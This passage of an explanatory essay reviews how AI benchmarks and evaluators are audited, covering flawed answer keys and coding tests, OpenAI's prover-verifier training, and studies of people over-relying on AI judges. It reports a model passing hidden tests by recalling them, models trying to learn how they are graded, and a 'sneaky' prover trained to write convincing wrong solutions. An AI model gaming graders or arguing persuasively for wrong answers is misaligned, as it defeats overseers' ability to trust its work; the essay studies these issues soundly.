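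Other cases were harder to classify. Physics PhD students reviewed each question along with the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review. Two students independently labelled 196 questions and agreed on 140 (71%). A third review settled the other 56. Another 54 questions had only one reviewer. The AI-written reviews may also have led the students to the same mistakes, so the exact split between the columns is less certain than the overall finding.

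The researchers then removed the flawed questions and tested the model again. Its average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of this rise probably comes from the removals. If the model had scored zero on all 86 removed questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to 82%. The removals are reasonable if the questions are flawed, but here too the reviewers looked only at questions where the grader had rejected the model's answers.

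The audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter physics, avoids this problem. Specialists reviewed every question, regardless of the model's answer, and were asked to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. This result is better evidence that the original benchmark understated the model's ability, although each question had only one reviewer and the repairs required some judgement.

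### Tests that reject correct programs

Software tests are harder to write than answer keys because many different programs can solve the same problem. A test suite has to accept all of them and reject everything else.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used coding benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source projects. In each task, a model reads a problem description and the existing code, then writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and removing the flawed ones.

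For the audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In one, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. A correct fix that used any other name would fail.
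- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

These are counts of faulty tasks, so they don't show how many correct solutions the tests rejected. They also reveal little about wrong solutions that passed, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed.

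A model can pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Models may also try to learn how they are graded, so the decision to show a verifier's rules to overseers is separate from the decision to show them to the graded model.

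OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

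This audit also looked for tests that were too lenient. Suppose a task asks for a function that finds the middle value of a list, and every test uses a list with an odd number of items. A function that crashes on even-length lists would pass. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, so an overseer who relied on agents alone might miss many lenient tests.

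The benchmark's pass rates suggest that models also passed some of the unfair tests. Besides the tasks with lenient tests, the engineers counted about 180 that were broken in other ways, such as by having hidden requirements. A model that failed all 180 and passed everything else would score about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. It must therefore have passed at least 36 of these tasks, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

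Lenient tests are probably a more serious fault for training than overly strict ones. Many reinforcement learning methods compare a policy's attempts at the same task, so the policy learns little if the tests reject every attempt. But if the tests accept an incomplete fix, the policy learns that incomplete fixes are good enough. Lenient tests are also harder to find, because nobody has a reason to investigate a pass. An overseer could look for them by having engineers read a random sample of passing solutions. Ansari and colleagues warn that training on flawed benchmarks could reinforce wrong behaviour, but neither they nor OpenAI report training a policy before and after correcting the key or the tests.

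### Training a model to be easier to check

Even a correct verifier may not help people understand an answer. In autumn 2026 OpenAI released a proof, along with a Lean version, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. In a talk abstract on Scott Aaronson's blog, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz described the written proof as not especially readable. Mathematicians can rely on Lean to check such a proof, but most fields have no proof checker, so people have to judge the answer by reading it.

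In an earlier OpenAI study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. They used school maths problems with known answers and two language models of different sizes. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions. The smaller one, which they call the verifier, estimates how likely each solution is to be correct. It learns its standard from examples, unlike Lean, which has a fixed one.

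Each round of training has two steps. First, the small model learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions using examples from earlier rounds. Then the prover practises in two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the small model, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, the more convincing one earns more. A simple rule that meets both conditions is

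$$r = q\,(1+v)$$

where $v$ is the small model's score from 0 to 1, and $q$ is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 otherwise. With invented scores, the rewards would be:

| Solution | Small model's score | Reward, helpful role | Reward, sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Wrong, with a subtle error | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
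| Wrong, with an obvious error | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The helpful role therefore rewards clarity, and the sneaky role rewards errors that are hard to find. The sneaky solutions train the small model to spot such errors. Without them, the prover might learn to exploit the small model's weaknesses instead of writing more clearly.

The researchers then gave people limited time to judge whether solutions were correct. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy in exchange for clearer solutions a "legibility tax".

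This is more direct evidence than most attempts to make evaluation understandable offer, because the researchers trained a policy and tested its answers on people. But people also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the errors in them became subtler. The same network plays both roles, so the training that makes its honest solutions easier to check also teaches it to write convincing wrong ones. A developer using this method would have to make sure the finished model stayed in the helpful role. The method also needs problems with known answers, and if the answer key is wrong, training will reward the helpful prover for arguing persuasively for the key's mistakes.

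## How explanations affect human raters

An evaluator's explanation can mislead people, as Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover did, even if nobody trained the evaluator to mislead. An overseer may accept a wrong verdict they would have rejected on their own if an AI judge gives sensible-looking reasons for it. Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor way to find out. Participants in Gajcin and colleagues' study found one set of rules more useful but predicted the judge's verdicts hardly any better with it. Comparing the judgments people make with and without the explanation is more informative.

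### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, made this comparison for fact-checking. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence stated that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

Three people with special training in fact-checking rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating became the reference label. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought needed no checking. "Accuracy" in the study means agreement with these labels.

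The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence word for word, explained what the evidence implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence. On average, about 33 runs passed an automatic format check, and the AI's final verdict was the majority verdict among those runs. Its confidence was the share of them that agreed with the final verdict. For example, if 27 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 82%. Confidence couldn't fall below 50% because there were only two possible verdicts. Verdicts with higher confidence were more likely to be correct.

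The human raters were crowd workers from the recruitment website Prolific. They took a short tutorial and a quiz, and could search the web themselves.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while a single crowd worker was right on 75.1% on average and the majority vote of several workers on 84.7%. An overseer who had to choose one rater for everything would therefore choose the AI. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowd.

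Jain and colleagues therefore used the crowd's verdict on the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest. The gain from routing cases in this way is

$$\text{gain} = f\,(h - a)$$

where $f$ is the share of cases that go to people, and $h$ and $a$ are the accuracy of people and the AI on those cases. Here $f$ is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, and $h - a$ is 10.8 percentage points, so the gain is 1.6 points. In numbers of sentences, the AI got about 169 of the 280 right and the crowd got about 200. The 31 extra correct verdicts raise overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

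Sending the other 1,638 sentences to people would have lowered accuracy, since the AI was right on about 92% of them and the crowd on about 87%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave the best combined result, which may slightly overstate the gain. However, combining AI and human ratings at the same threshold also beat the AI alone in a later round with new human ratings.

The formula also shows that routing is useless when people are no better than the AI on the cases it is unsure about, because $h - a$ is then zero or negative. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, when they extended the approach to other subjects. Their questions came from nine existing datasets and ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and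 the majority vote of Prolific workers was right 49.9% of the time. Routing raised the combined accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so sending each question to whichever would answer it correctly would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The AI's confidence was similar for its right and wrong answers, so it could not be used to find those questions. On the deception questions, it predicted whether the AI was right no better than chance. An overseer who plans to review only low-confidence verdicts should first check, on a labelled sample, that people do better than the AI on them.

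### Nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI's output could help people with the 280 uncertain sentences, even though the AI was less accurate than people on those sentences. They divided Prolific workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. In a version the researchers call debate, raters saw one full fact-check arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

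To measure over-reliance, the researchers looked only at sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong, and compared the accuracy of the two kinds of rater:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{unaided}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{aided}}$$

Measuring over-reliance requires a comparison with unaided raters, because sentences that mislead the AI tend to be difficult for people too. The unaided group saw nothing from the AI and still got 38.5% of these sentences wrong, so counting every shared mistake as over-reliance would greatly exaggerate it.

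The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the unaided group.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
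| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

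Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences where it was wrong. For a rater who judged all 280 sentences, that would mean 25 more correct answers where the AI was right and 18 fewer where it was wrong. The evidence alone would add about 14 correct answers where the AI was right and 3 where it was wrong. The evidence probably helped because a quotation from a website can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

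The best version depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects stayed the same, showing the verdict and reasoning would beat showing the evidence alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of cases. It was right on only 60.5% of the uncertain sentences. An explanation that works well across all of an evaluator's verdicts may therefore be a bad choice for the difficult ones that reach a person.

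Debate seemed to prevent over-reliance, but it also kept raters from benefiting when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored the debate because it had twice as much text as the next longest version and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that any of this help worked. The drop in accuracy with the two versions that combined evidence, reasoning and a verdict was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The improvement from search results and evidence was less certain (p = 0.023), and it was the best of nine comparisons. If none of the nine had a real effect, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one result that strong.

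### Warnings, bonuses and other people's results

All the aided raters saw warnings that the AI's information could be misleading, but three of the groups still over-relied on it. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. The study had no group without warnings, so over-reliance might have been worse without them.

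The researchers also offered some raters a bonus that would double their pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

Another fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of adding an explanation to an AI verdict. Every participant saw the verdict, a figure for its certainty and two documents as evidence, and some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports that the explanations did not increase over-reliance and that people used the evidence to spot misleading explanations. This does not contradict the earlier results, because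 the participants without an explanation also saw the verdict and the certainty figure, which together were enough to cause over-reliance in the DeepMind experiment. *Show me the evidence* therefore can't establish whether people would have done better without the verdict.

Xu and colleagues tested a different kind of help on the questions where their AI was least confident. They showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the DeepMind definition, because the raters did no worse than they had unaided, even where the AI was wrong. They had mostly adopted the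 AI's correct answers without getting better at catching its mistakes.

### The benefit disappeared with practice

To measure how much the evidence would improve the combined system, Jain and colleagues needed enough ratings for a majority vote, so they repeated the evidence version and opened it to all previous participants. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided people.

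However, the 89.3% came from the first round of the study, when the raters had less experience. In a third round, unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, slightly more than the less experienced raters got right with the evidence. Routing to these unaided raters gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, and routing to raters with the evidence gave 90.5%. Practice could therefore account for at least half of the two-point gain.

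Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now reduced their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The researchers also tried sending people more of the sentences on which the AI was fairly reliable, where seeing its verdict might have helped, but showing everything was not the best option at any threshold.

Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting the help they give as raters improve. Practice may plausibly explain the change, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Either way, a test on newcomers is weak evidence of how the same explanation will affect someone who has overseen an evaluator for months.

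The study has other limits as a guide to overseers' work. The raters were crowd workers judging single sentences that were either accurate or not. Comparing two long answers that are both partly right is harder. Majority voting also improved accuracy more than any of the explanations did, by about nine points in the repeated evidence experiment, and a single overseer doesn't have that advantage. The researchers measured the quality of the ratings but did not train a policy on them.

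### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried giving raters criticism of an answer instead of a verdict on it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to review code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT quotes a passage of the code and comments on what is wrong with it, so the reader knows where to look.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and described each one, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what the bugs were, they could easily tell whether a critique had found them. A reward model was trained on these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained on the reward model's scores.

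In the main test in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each task. Some started from a critique by CriticGPT, which they could edit. They often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. A second contractor preferred the assisted review to an unassisted one more than 60% of the time.

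The assisted reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than the unaided human reviews. The contractors evidently caught some of CriticGPT's false claims and missed others. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made mistakes after seeing invented bugs. The results do not separate correct comments from false ones, so they give no measure of over-reliance comparable to DeepMind's.

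A developer can adjust how many problems such a critic reports. McAleese and colleagues generated several critiques of the same code and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a setting. Suppose a short critique has three comments and a score of 2.0, and a long one has six comments and a score of 1.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the short one wins by 2.3 to 2.0, and with $\lambda = 0.3$ the long one wins by 3.2 to 2.9. Longer critiques find more real bugs and also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance produces the best training data.

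They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who checked "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Much of this difference probably reflects real errors that the first contractor missed. But the two percentages come from different sets of answers, and some reviewers may have believed a false critique, so the 24% is not a reliable measure of missed errors.

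Ideally, the researchers would have trained one policy on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They note that this assumption could be wrong, because a critic may introduce a consistent bias into the ratings.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

People can defer to an automated evaluator even when it explains nothing. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. Some were told the grade came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI system. The grade was always wrong. The work deserved either 8 or 2, which teachers could easily work out from a list that marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect.

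The study measured the difference between the grade each teacher gave and the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Grade under review | Average distance, colleague's grade | Average distance, AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%, and the estimated difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. When the grade was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference.

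The label had a small effect compared with the error that remained under both labels. With all the information in front of them, teachers were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, roughly half to two thirds of the original 3-point error. People seem to shift towards a wrong grade no matter who gave it, and the AI label made this somewhat worse in one direction.

An overseer who samples an evaluator's scores could easily have the same blind spot. If people accept harsh automated scores too readily, they will report fewer of the good answers that the evaluator scores too low, and it will look more accurate on those answers than it is. To check for this, the overseer could have people grade some of the same answers without seeing any score.

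It is less clear why the teachers deferred to the AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a belief that the AI was more competent. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both scenarios, so this explanation is tentative at best. The effect was statistically significant only among younger teachers and those confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and their older or less confident colleagues were uncertain.

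Each teacher reviewed one exercise in a short online survey, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity in return. Teachers might be more careful when grading their own students, or less careful after grading many exercises in a row. The experiment did not test whether an explanation would have helped them.

### Evidence before the verdict

An AI judge usually presents its verdict and its reasons together, and raters at DeepMind over-relied on this combination. A safer design would first show the overseer the material the judge found, such as the passages it considers wrong and any sources it checked, and ask for the overseer's own verdict before showing the judge's. Earlier experiments that Jain and colleagues review found that people over-rely less when they have to decide before they see the AI's answer. This order also gives the overseer an independent verdict to compare with the judge's,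 which they need to find a discrepancy.

Evidence can also mislead if the judge quotes only the passages that support its view. The DeepMind system automatically checked that its quotations appeared word for word in the search results, and a similar program could check a judge's quotations against the answers it graded. Neither check would detect omitted passages, so the overseer still needs the full answers.

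A reward model doesn't provide sources or quotations. The nearest equivalent is a pair of edited answers with their scores, which lets the overseer see what changed and decide whether it should matter. This seems better than just stating that the model rewards confidence, but none of these experiments tested it. They all studied help with individual cases, so they provide little evidence about general descriptions such as an ARGO rubric.

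Sometimes it may be better to give no help. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found in an earlier experiment that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The paper recommends sending most cases to either a doctor or the AI alone, rather than to a doctor with AI help, unless doctors can learn to use the predictions better. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI-assisted teams did no better than teams without AI at checking whether social science results could be reproduced.

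A developer can test an explanation before relying on it by giving raters cases where the evaluator's verdict is known to be wrong and showing the explanation to only half of the raters. Suppose unaided raters are right on 60% of these cases, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 50%. The test then needs nearly 400 independent ratings per group. At the DeepMind raters' pace of about 14 an hour, that is roughly 28 hours of work per group. Cases where the evaluator is right would add to this time, but the test needs some because raters who saw only wrong verdicts would soon learn to reject them all. The developer would also have to repeat the test as the overseers gained experience.

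Resisting a wrong verdict is only useful if the overseer can act on it, and OpenAI's expert testers could not stop the GPT-4o update.
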